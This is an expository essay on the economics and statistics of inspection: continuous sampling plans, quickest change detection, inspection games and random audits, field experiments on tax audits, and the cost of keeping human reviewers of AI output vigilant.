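If the check catches only a share d of faults, the number that slip through rises from 1/ε to 1/(εd). For a new kind of fault that the check can't detect, d is zero, so even an inspector who checked every item would miss all of these faults and see only clean results.

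### What a clean record proves

The rule that a clean record of n checks puts the base rate below about 3/n can be derived as follows. If a share p of items is faulty, the chance that n independent checks all find no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher base rate, the chance of a clean record is below 5%.

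An inspector needs 3,000 clean checks to bring the limit on the base rate down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%. Only checked items count, so an inspector who has sampled 1% of a million items has a record of 10,000. If the check detects a fraction d of faults, the limit after n clean checks rises from 3/n to 3/(nd).

A clean record is also weaker evidence about future faults than people may expect. Baudin (2017) points out that dividing the number of faults by the number of items gives a new supplier with one perfect delivery a 100% chance of another. He recommends Laplace's rule of succession, which the inspectors used earlier to estimate the base rate from their own checks. Under this rule, a supplier who has delivered 1,000 clean parts has only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, and that chance rises to 99.9% after a million clean parts.

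Even those figures hold only if the parts are independent. A supplier's 1,000 parts from one run on one machine setting may be closer to a single trial than to 1,000. Results from before a jump in the base rate also can't be used to estimate the new rate. An inspector who checks only the minimum 1% of items has to wait for 30,000 items to go by to collect the 300 clean checks that would show the current fault rate is below 1%.

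### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

An inspector who returns to full checking after finding a fault also needs to know when to check less again. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for this, now called CSP-1, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have no faults, then checks only a fraction of items, and returns to checking every item as soon as a checked item is faulty.

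In the running case, the inspector might require 300 clean items in a row and then sample 1%. If the inspector removes every fault they find, the long-run results at different constant base rates are:

| Base rate | Share of items checked | Share of items that are faulty and get through | Cost per item | Cost of the better of checking all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
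| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.48% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.83% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 81% | 0.38% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 5% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plan comes close to the better all-or-none policy in most rows, and the inspector doesn't need to know the base rate. The share of items that are faulty and get through peaks at about 0.87%, when the base rate is around 1.2%. Quality engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit, and it is a worst-case guarantee as long as the base rate is constant. Derman and colleagues modify what the inspector does after finding a fault, and work out limits for the modified plans that hold even if the base rate changes.

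The plan does worst at a base rate of 2%, where the inspector sometimes switches to sampling by mistake. The 3/n limit applies to a fixed number of checks, but this inspector keeps checking until 300 items in a row are clean. At 2%, that takes about 21,400 items on average. The inspector then samples until the next find, missing about 99 faults before it. At 5%, the wait would be about 96 million items, so in practice the inspector checks everything indefinitely, and the company would do better to fix the process.

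CEBRA's *Inspection efficiency* reports that the Australian government has adopted plans of this type at the border for some low-risk plant products. Importers qualify for the scheme by consistently meeting biosecurity requirements, according to ABARES's *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*. But importers can change their behavior in response to inspection, so the figures for chance faults may not apply to them.

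### Paying to watch for a change

Dodge's plan records each check only as a pass or a fail, but many checks produce a measurement. A run of slightly high readings can show that a machine is drifting before it makes anything faulty. Statisticians who work on *quickest change detection* study how to notice such a change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The observer scores each reading by the logarithm of how many times more probable it would be after the change than before it. The observer adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Scores are negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the total stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

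*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm long before the change.

CUSUM uses every reading, which is wasteful if readings are expensive and changes are rare. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) add a penalty for each reading taken before the change. Their observer tracks the probability q that the change has already happened. The observer skips the next reading if q is below a lower threshold, takes it if q is between the lower and upper thresholds, and raises the alarm if q is above the upper one.

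The observer resumes because q rises even when nobody is looking. If the change has a probability ρ of happening in each period, then after a skipped reading

new q = q + (1 − q)ρ

In one of their examples, ρ is 1% and the thresholds are 20% and 98%. If a reading brings q down to 15%, the observer skips seven periods before looking again. If it brings q down to 5%, the observer skips 18 periods. The inspectors in the earlier section who wrongly stopped for good assumed a fixed base rate, so their estimates stayed the same while they skipped. An observer who allows for change becomes less sure over time and eventually has to look.

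In simulations where the average reading jumped by one standard deviation, the observer could skip about 25% of the readings before the change with almost no extra delay in detecting it, and up to 70% with a delay 10% longer than under full observation. *Quickest Change Detection*, a later survey by Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), gives a more cautious estimate, that the number of readings can be cut by more than half while the delay stays within 10% of that under full observation. Both results are for normally distributed readings and moderate false-alarm rates.

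Larger cuts in the number of readings delay detection much more. In one simulation, the observer took readings in only 7.5% of the periods before the change, and the delay in detecting it rose to 30 periods, compared with about 13 with readings in every period.

Banerjee and Veeravalli also compare their rule with tossing a coin before each reading to decide whether to take it. When changes are rare, the coin leads to much longer delays in detecting them for the same number of readings before the change. An observer using the coin skips readings at the same rate before and after the change, even when the latest results look suspicious. Under their rule, the observer skips mostly when the evidence is reassuring and takes every reading once it isn't. The rule's advantage shrinks when changes are frequent, because the observer then learns less from past readings than from the passage of time.

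Random timing is also inefficient for hidden failures. If checks happen at random moments, on average T days apart, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of T days, instead of T/2 with regular checks. Even with the best choice of T, the cost is 41% higher than with regular checks. Random timing can be worth the extra cost when people would exploit a predictable schedule, but not for a generator, whose faults arise by chance.

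The 2011 rule requires the observer to know ρ, which is unknown in most applications. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version based on CUSUM that avoids this requirement. When the total falls below zero, the observer skips some readings before resetting it to zero, rather than resetting it immediately. The further the total has fallen, the more readings the observer skips.

That version still assumes that the observer knows what readings will look like after the change. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024), the observer specifies only a range of possible changes and calculates scores for the one that is hardest to detect. Suppose readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the observer wants to detect any rise in the average of at least 0.5. The score for a reading x is then 0.5x − 0.125. To skip about half of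 the readings, the observer stops taking them when the total is negative and adds 0.125 for each skipped period until the total returns to zero. Starting from a total of zero, a reading of 0 leads to one skipped period, a reading of −1 leads to five, and a reading of 1 leads to none.

In simulations, this observer skipped half the readings before the change and detected it almost as quickly as one who used them all. The method depends on a good choice of the smallest change worth detecting. In the example, a rise of less than 0.25 would leave the average score negative, so the total would keep falling back and the observer would raise the alarm only by chance.

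Hou and colleagues also tested the method on COVID-19 case counts from two American counties in 2020, with random noise added to imitate other infections. The method detected both outbreaks within a week of when cases began to rise significantly. This is weak evidence for the method, because the outbreaks were large enough that deciding by coin toss whether to take each reading also detected them, though less consistently.

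More recent work lets the observer choose between checks of different quality. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, give the example of a security system with a cheap motion sensor and an expensive camera. The observer starts with the camera and switches to the motion sensor when the total falls below zero. The observer switches back when the motion sensor's readings push the total above zero, or after a set number of readings. The extra delay in detection compared with using the camera all the time stays below a fixed limit, however strict the observer is about false alarms. Another version of the rule also allows periods with both sensors off.

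*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, October 2026) extends the method to changes whose form the observer doesn't know in advance. It ranks each check by how well it would reveal the change that is hardest for that check to detect. Suppose a worn camera could barely distinguish the faintest possible intruder from background clutter, but a microphone could still detect one. The observer should then treat the microphone as the better sensor, even if the camera would show most intruders more clearly.

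## Random audits of people who respond to them

A supplier who could save money by using a cheaper material is more tempted to do so when checks are rare. The base rate of substitution therefore depends on the checks and may be low only because of them, whereas a generator fails just as often whether or not anyone plans to test it.

A long run of clean checks is a good reason to check less when faults arise by chance. But when people respond to checks, the same run could mean either that the checks are unnecessary or that they are deterring violations. An auditor who decides only by comparing the observed base rate with the break-even rate may drop the checks that keep the base rate low.

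### The inspection game

Suppose a supplier gains 10 by cheating on an item if nobody notices, and loses 90, in fines and lost business, if an auditor does. Call the gain g and the loss F. If the auditor looks at a share a of items, cheating earns (1 − a)g − aF on average. Setting this to zero gives

deterrence threshold = g / (g + F)

which is 10% here. At any higher audit rate, a supplier who cares only about money stays honest. Auditing 11% of items deters this supplier just as well as auditing all of them.

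Each violation does damage worth 100, like a missed fault in the running case. The audit comes after delivery, so catching the violation recovers only 20 of that. An audit costs 1, so it pays for itself if more than one item in 20 is a violation. Leaving aside the damage that a violation does in any case, the payoffs are:

| | Auditor looks | Auditor doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cheats | Supplier −90, auditor +19 | Supplier +10, auditor 0 |
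| Supplier is honest | Supplier 0, auditor −1 | Supplier 0, auditor 0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the auditor always checks, suppliers stay honest and the auditor has no reason to check, but if the auditor stops, suppliers cheat and the auditor has a reason to start again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the two conditions for this cycle: auditing a known violator must be worth the cost, and the certainty of an audit must be enough to deter cheating.

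In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The auditor checks a random 10% of items, which makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for suppliers on average. Suppliers cheat on a random 5%, so the auditor expects to do equally well whether it checks an item or skips it. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

The violation rate therefore equals the auditor's break-even rate, which is the cost of an audit divided by the value of catching a violation. If catching one saved the full 100, violations would settle at 1%.

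### Larger fines and fewer audits

If the supplier's loss rises from 90 to 190, the deterrence threshold falls to 10/200, or 5%, so the auditor audits half as often. Violations stay at 5%, because neither the cost of an audit nor the value of a catch has changed. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this kind of reasoning to criminals and the police. By the same logic, making catches more valuable to the auditor should reduce violations, but Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, argues that it increases them when the inspector moves first.

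This result shouldn't be taken as advice about fines because it depends on the auditor being unable to promise an audit rate in advance and on every audit costing the same. Suppose instead that the cost of an additional audit rises in proportion to the audit rate, reaching 1 when the auditor looks at 10% of items. The original fine gives the same outcome as before, but the larger one halves both audits and violations. The auditor looks at 5% of items, where an additional audit costs only 0.5, so violations settle at 2.5%. In *Audit the Auditors*, Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) find the same pattern in a model with rising costs, where a larger penalty leads to more care and less verification.

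Another objection is that real people may not reach the equilibrium. At equilibrium, each side is indifferent between its options, so it has no positive reason to choose exactly the right odds. Those odds also depend on the other side's payoffs, which it may not know.

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half could steal money from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The punishment was 6 points in 15 of each person's rounds and 25 points in the other 15, and about half of the participants faced the harsher punishment first.

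In equilibrium, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead, both fell. Punishment affected theft more strongly than inspection, and inspections fell by much less than the theory predicts. Rising audit costs can't explain this, because the cost of an inspection was fixed. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

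### Promising an audit rate

Suppose the auditor can announce an audit rate in advance and stick to it. At exactly 10%, suppliers are indifferent between complying and cheating, so they might still cheat. The auditor therefore announces a slightly higher rate, and violations disappear.

| Policy | Share of items audited | Violations | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 100% | 100 |
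| Auditor decides item by item | 10% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Auditor commits to just over 10% | 10% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Auditor commits to checking everything | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

(The cost is the damage plus the cost of audits, minus what the auditor recovers.)

The auditor does about the same amount of work in the second and third rows, but the promise cuts the total cost by a factor of 50. A larger fine now helps too, because it lets the auditor promise fewer audits. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, for many people making claims of different sizes. Larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help a committed auditor, even if those people settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. They also show that an exactly optimal audit rate may not exist, for the same reason that the auditor here must promise slightly more than 10%.

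Every audit now finds nothing, so each one loses 1 when judged by its own result. But without audits every supplier would cheat, so each audit prevents about 1,000 of damage that does not appear in the audit results.

An auditor might promise to audit 10% of items but estimate the violation rate from past results, using the rule of succession as the inspectors did earlier. After 19 clean audits, which takes about 190 items, the estimate is 1/21, or 4.8%. This is below the break-even rate of 5%, so the auditor stops auditing without saying so.

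Suppliers soon have reason to suspect that the auditor is no longer auditing 10% of items, because at that rate a run of 29 items without an audit would have less than a 5% chance. One supplier tries cheating, gains 10 and tries again. Others follow until everyone is cheating. The auditor is then saving 0.1 per item, while the cheating does 100 in damage per item.

If the damage stays hidden, the auditor's records still show 19 audits and no violations, so the auditor has no reason to look again. If the damage is discovered, the auditor starts checking everything. If the auditor then finds ten violations before suppliers stop cheating, the estimate rises to 35%, and it takes another 190 clean audits to bring it back below 5%. The auditor then stops again, and the cycle repeats.

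At each step the auditor does what is locally rational, but mistakenly treats the violation rate as a fixed trait of the suppliers. The auditor needs to know how suppliers would behave without audits, and no number of clean audits at a constant rate can show that. Das and colleagues describe an auditor who learns better by committing to different audit policies in successive rounds and comparing the outcomes. This auditor's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

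A sampling floor prevents the collapse only if it is high enough to deter cheating. The 1% floor that worked for chance faults in the previous section would leave a cheating supplier with an average gain of 9 per item. The floor needed here depends on g and F, not on how often violations occur.

A manager can't easily tell from the number of catches whether an auditor is keeping the promise to audit, because an auditor who deters everyone and one who never looks both report zero. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, study an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring would lead to the same count, the authority can get the agent to carry out only the lowest of them. They also find that harsher punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can get. A manager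 should therefore count completed audits as well as catches.

If an auditor promises exactly ten audits in every 100 deliveries, a supplier who has counted ten can safely cheat on the rest. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modeled this problem as an inspector spreading a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods while the other side counts them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends his model to repeated violations. In its solution, the inspector's probability of visiting doesn't depend on whether anyone cheated during an earlier period without a visit, which the inspector normally wouldn't know. A simpler defense is to give each delivery a separate 10% chance of an audit, so that suppliers can't use past audits to predict the next one. The number of audits in 100 deliveries would then usually fall between 4 and 16.

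### Why the best audits are random

Economists study a broader version of the problem, in which people report something about themselves and an authority can pay to verify the report. Robert Townsend introduced this framework, called *costly state verification*, in 1979. A lender, for example, can't see how much a borrower has earned without paying for an investigation.

Kim Border and Joel Sobel showed in 1987 why a tax authority should often choose its audits at random. Suppose some taxpayers have 10 and others have 100, and the authority wants to collect 55 from each of the richer ones. A rich taxpayer who claims to have 10 pays 10 if the authority doesn't audit the claim, and loses all 100 if it does. If the authority audits low claims with probability a, a rich taxpayer who lies pays 100a + 10(1 − a) on average, which reaches 55 when a is 50%. Auditing every low claim would also keep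 the rich honest, but at twice the cost, so the authority does better to audit a random half. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png also found random audits optimal in 1989.

In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) revisit Border and Sobel's model and identify the exception. If the authority takes everything from people below some level, they have nothing more to lose by lying, so only an audit that is sure to happen deters them. The result resembles a debt, where the lender investigates every borrower who fails to pay a fixed sum and no one who pays it.

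Their analysis also shows why an honest person may deserve a refund after an audit. Paying a refund to everyone who claims a low income would attract liars who hope to escape the audit, whereas only honest people receive a refund if the authority confirms each claim before paying. The authority should therefore pay as much as it can through these post-audit refunds before paying anything to people it hasn't audited.

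Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* for an authority that can perform only a fixed number of audits. Their example is a regulator that hands out carbon permits to firms, each of which wants as many as possible. A firm can accept a basic allowance and avoid any audit. If it asks for more, it enters a pool for random audits, and its chance of being audited rises with the size of its request. An honest firm receives its full request if audited and less if not, while a firm caught lying gets nothing. The regulator sets the odds so that every lie is equally unattractive, because deterring one lie more than the others would waste audits.

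Audits can also follow a partly predictable schedule. In *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, Ravikumar and Zhang (2011) consider taxpayers who start with a low income and may at any time move to a permanently higher one, which they can hide. The best policy in this model runs in cycles. The tax authority promises not to audit a taxpayer until they have reported a low income for a set length of time, then audits them at random. An audit that confirms the low income starts a new cycle.

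A guaranteed quiet period works here, even though taxpayers know they won't be audited during it, partly because the high income is permanent. A taxpayer who starts hiding it during the quiet period must keep hiding it after audits begin. The authority also uses the tax system to make reporting a low income less attractive the longer a taxpayer does it. This burdens taxpayers who really are poor, and the burden grows until an audit becomes worth its cost. The same quiet period wouldn't deter a supplier who can cheat on one delivery and have nothing left to hide by the next, because the supplier would know when it could cheat without being caught.

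### When the auditor cannot make a credible promise

These designs assume that the authority will carry out audits that it expects will find nothing. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, explains why a contract may not be able to guarantee this. A court can check whether an audit took place, but if none did, it can hardly check whether the authority followed the required odds of auditing. Many real contracts mention that verification may happen without stating how often.

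In Strausz's model, an employer pays a worker a wage unless a check reveals shirking. If the wage is 20, a check costs the employer 1, and the worker values avoiding the effort of work at 2, then the employer checks 10% of the time and the worker shirks 5% of the time, as in the inspection game. The worker can't always work in equilibrium, because the employer would then never check and the worker would gain by shirking.

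Extra information can hurt an employer who sees how the project turned out before deciding whether to check. A success suggests that the worker did the job, so the employer is less inclined to check, and a worker who shirked but got lucky is more likely to go undetected. To restore the incentive to work, the employer must widen the gap between what the worker is paid when shirking is proven and when it isn't, which can be expensive or impossible. The information would never harm an employer who could commit in advance, since they could promise to ignore it.

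In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) proposes keeping some information from the auditor. A company buys from a producer whose costs may be high or low. If the producer revealed its costs directly, the company would have no reason to pay for an audit, and the producer would then have no reason to tell the truth. Fahad Khalil showed in 1997 that the company can gain if the producer chooses its contract partly at random. In Pollrich's scheme, the producer reports to a mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The company sees the contract but not the report, so it remains unsure about the costs and an audit can still be worthwhile.

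Before 2002, American accounting firms relied heavily on reviews by their peers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created a public inspector, the PCAOB. Gao and colleagues model peer reviewers as experts who can sense when an audit has gone wrong but decide afterward how hard to look, and the PCAOB as an inspector that lacks this insight but commits to a level of effort in advance. In practice, both have some insight and some ability to commit.

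Expertise works better than commitment only if the expert's insight is strong enough. Suppose the penalty for an accounting firm and the loss an inspection can prevent are each 0.8 times the relevant cost of effort in the model. The firm then detects 15% of bad projects if the reviewer has neither insight nor commitment, 19% if the reviewer can commit, and 32% if the reviewer has perfect insight. Higher inspection costs favor commitment, because they make an expert who suspects a problem less willing to inspect to confirm it.

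### What happened when governments changed the audit rate

Since clean audits can't show whether audits deter violations, the best evidence comes from changing the audit rate at random and measuring violations independently of the audits. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of projects. Before construction began, officials in 283 of the villages learned that an audit was certain.

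Olken measured theft independently by sending engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and surveyors to find out local prices and wages. They compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. The gap averaged about 24% across villages. It was about eight percentage points smaller in villages that expected an audit, enough to make the audits worth their cost. Efforts to involve more villagers in monitoring had little effect on average.

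Even so, almost 20% of spending was missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors mostly found procedural problems and seldom had evidence that could prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives in the audited villages, which suggests that some officials switched to another form of corruption.

What deters a violator is the chance of being caught, and an audit may miss the violation. If audits catch only 5% of cheating suppliers in the running example, even a certain audit leaves the chance of being caught below the 10% threshold. False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because honest suppliers may also be punished. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

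deterrence threshold = g / (d(g + F) − fF)

For a test that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest items, the threshold rises from 10% to about 13%.

*How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?* (Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz, 2024) reports an experiment that varied the audit rate more finely. Many Bulgarian employers pay part of their workers' wages in unreported cash to save on payroll tax. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote to randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms, telling each that it had a 1%, 10%, 40% or 60% chance of an audit in the coming months. The authority then audited them at those rates. A control group received a neutral letter about the tax website, and other firms received appeals to civic duty.

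The main analysis compares 5,540 control firms with 650 to 2,908 firms at each audit rate. Firms told they had a 60% chance of being audited reported about $353 more in wages per month than the control group, whose average before the experiment was about $4,000. The most effective moral appeal raised reported wages by $165. The effects of the low audit rates faded after about four months, while those of the 40% and 60% rates lasted longer. Letters that mentioned a possible audit without giving a probability had less effect than letters that gave a high one, so firms seem to have paid attention to the stated probability.

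The experiment can't show how firms would respond to a permanent audit rate, because each letter concerned only the next few months. It is also unclear what firms believed beforehand. In a separate survey, similar firms put their chance of an inspection at 47% on average, when the true figure was about 6%. However, many had left the response slider near the middle. If the survey is even roughly right, a 10% chance announced in a letter was lower than some firms had expected.

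Firms in Uruguay responded differently. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 20,440 firms. Letters about audits increased tax compliance, but not in the way one would expect if firms were weighing the odds of an audit and the penalty. A deterrence threshold calculated from g and F is therefore only a starting point, and an auditor should test audit rates on either side of it.

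Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that American taxpayers generally comply better after a face-to-face audit, but that cheaper audits by mail sometimes make later compliance worse. This may be because a taxpayer who hides something from a mail audit learns how little it can detect.

### Honest mistakes

Random audits deter people who are deciding whether to break a rule. A supplier who doesn't know that an item is faulty isn't making that decision, so a higher audit rate or a larger fine doesn't change how likely the fault is.

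Suppose every supplier is honest but 2% of items contain mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Auditing 10% of deliveries finds a tenth of the mistakes, after most of the damage is done. The audits cost 0.1 per item and recover 0.04. To prevent the damage, an inspector would have to check items before they go out, and at a base rate of 2%, checking every item is worthwhile. An audit rate that deters cheats can therefore be far too low to control mistakes.

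Carelessness falls in between. The accounting firms in Gao and colleagues' model never choose to approve a bad project, but they choose how hard to look for problems, and they look harder when they might be inspected. The prospect of an audit can reduce only the mistakes that extra care would prevent. It won't help a worker who is already careful but has poor instructions or a faulty gauge, and fining that worker for an honest error may teach others to hide theirs.

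## Paying for vigilance and planting known errors

Random audits can deter a dishonest supplier, but the person who carries them out may have little reason to look hard. A checker on a fixed wage does all the work of looking and loses nothing when a fault gets through. Skipping is therefore rational for the checker, however common or rare faults are, so the employer has to supply a reason to check.

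Recent work on this problem centers on people who approve or correct AI output, such as image labels or draft contracts. The employer usually can't see how carefully a person checked, but can pay for accurate results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

### The price of accuracy

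Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who checks an AI's work. The AI gets an item wrong with probability p, the base rate the reviewer faces, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, the reviewer catches and corrects a share e of the AI's errors at a personal cost of e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

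Suppose the employer pays R for each correct item. A reviewer who makes no effort is still correct whenever the AI is, and earns R(1 − p) on average. Effort adds pRe to that. The reviewer therefore chooses e to make pRe − e²/2 as large as possible, which gives

effort = R × p

To hold effort at 0.5, the employer must pay 50 per correct item when the AI errs on 1% of items, and 500 when it errs on 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all the money pays for items the AI got right by itself.

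In the running case, a missed error does damage worth 100. At an error rate of 1%, an effort of 0.5 prevents damage of 0.5 per item, which is four times what the effort costs. But the employer would have to pay 100 times the benefit to get that effort, so paying nothing and accepting the errors is better. The table shows the employer's cheapest policy at several error rates.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct item | Reviewer's effort | Damage per item | Employer's total cost per item |
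|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 1 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This employer would rather have an AI that errs on 30% of items than one that errs on 5%, because keeping a reviewer alert costs less when errors are common. An AI that errs on 1% is better than either, even if nobody checks it. The exact figures depend on assuming that full effort catches every error and that correcting an error costs nothing extra, but Bastani and Cachon reach similar conclusions. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that a rational employer may delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

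They also see an advantage in AI that is predictably weak at some tasks. Suppose an AI has a 1% error rate, all its errors fall in one tenth of the items, and the reviewer can tell which tenth. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so pay of 5 per correct item is enough to induce an effort of 0.5, and the reviewer can accept the other items without checking them. The employer pays about 0.5 per item overall, instead of 50, and still catches half the errors.

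Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related effect in investment projects that people and AI carry out together. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. That makes shirking more attractive, so workers can command a larger premium over the pay that would compensate them for the work.

### Can a better pay rule avoid the problem?

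Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear rule, which pays a fixed amount for each correct item, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because an employer who pays only for a randomly checked tenth of the items must pay ten times as much for each one to give the reviewer the same incentive.

Their more general theorem covers every pay rule that depends only on which items were correct, including bonuses for high scores and pay based on agreement with other reviewers. To sustain a given effort, pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. This requirement is much weaker than the one for linear pay. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/p grows tenfold, but its logarithm grows by only half.

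The general theorem is also limited, because its proof requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate p can choose a rule to suit it, such as paying only for batches of 100 items with no errors left after review. At an error rate of 1%, a prize of about 82 per batch makes an effort of 0.5 the reviewer's best choice, and the reviewer wins the prize about 61% of the time. Pay then averages 0.5 per item, compared with 50 under the linear rule. At an error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 items and a prize of about 824 give the same average.

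This scheme has serious drawbacks. A reviewer who works exactly as hard as the employer wants still earns nothing on about two batches in five. The employer also has to find every error in each batch, which may mean checking all the items again. If missed errors became known without a second check, the scheme could work, but then a fine would be simpler.

The theorems rule out fines by assuming that pay can't be negative. Without that assumption, the employer could charge the reviewer 50 for each missed error when p is 1%. At an effort of 0.5, the fines would average 0.25 per item, so a fixed fee of 0.375 would cover both the fines and the reviewer's effort. The employer's net cost would be only 0.125 per item and would stay the same as the AI improved. But each miss would cancel the fees for 133 items, or for 1,333 items at an error rate of 0.1%, and even a reviewer working as agreed would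 expect to miss half of all errors. Few people would accept such a contract or be able to pay the fines. The paradox therefore depends on limited liability, which also weakened the incentive to prepare for rare events.

### Reviewers who have good reason to look less

In these models the reviewer always starts from the AI's answer. The worker in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* can also do the task by hand, and small differences in ability can produce large differences in behavior. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it.

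Suppose this worker is poor at spotting AI errors, so checking isn't worthwhile, and doing the task by hand takes effort valued at 2. Handing the task to the AI saves the worker that effort but loses them 1.4 through more frequent failures, so they delegate. The institution loses 2.6 from the failures and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort. If the effort were valued at slightly less than 1.4, the same worker would do every task by hand.

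A better AI can make the result worse. A worker whose manual cost is 1 doesn't use the AI that succeeds 65% of the time, but does use one that succeeds 70% of the time, because delegation then loses only 0.7. The upgrade leaves the institution 1.0 worse off, even though the worker made no mistake.

The paper finds that paying workers directly for verification, where the employer can observe it, makes them check AI output more often. That fits the earlier experiment in which a bonus for each check worked better than making checks cheaper. But an employer who can see only clicks or time on a page may get perfunctory checks, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the worker was looking for errors.

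Workers may also misjudge the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who divide limited time among projects. If they judge the AI correctly, a larger AI model raises their total output, because they can safely spend less time on each project. If they overrate it, they cut their effort so far that a larger model can lower the total. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Telling people how good the AI is would fix overrating, but it can't remove the contracting paradox, which arises among reviewers who know the error rate exactly.

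Time pressure gives reviewers another reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team with a queue of drafts to review, where time spent on one draft also delays the drafts behind it. Other things equal, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the team's capacity in use, so the wait is nine times as long at 90% as at 50%. As the queue grows, the team does best to check only the riskier drafts, and to check even those less thoroughly. In the running case, if delays raised the full cost of a check from 1 to 3, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to 3%.

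Skipped checks can add to the queue later, because some missed errors come back as rework. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and reviewing an AI draft takes ten minutes. If 5% of the drafts come back and each then needs 20 hours of repairs, using AI takes 70 minutes per task on average, so an overloaded team would fall further behind by using it.

### What reviewers did in experiments

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured how people's effort changes with an AI's confidence. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70% of the statements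 rated at 70% were true.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. In the second stage, they consulted outside sources for 63% of statements when they could see the AI's estimates and 69% when they couldn't.

The direction matches the theory, but the simple model above predicts no effort when the AI is certain. Participants must have spent some of the remaining time reading the statement and entering an answer. They may also have enjoyed the task, or not fully believed the AI.

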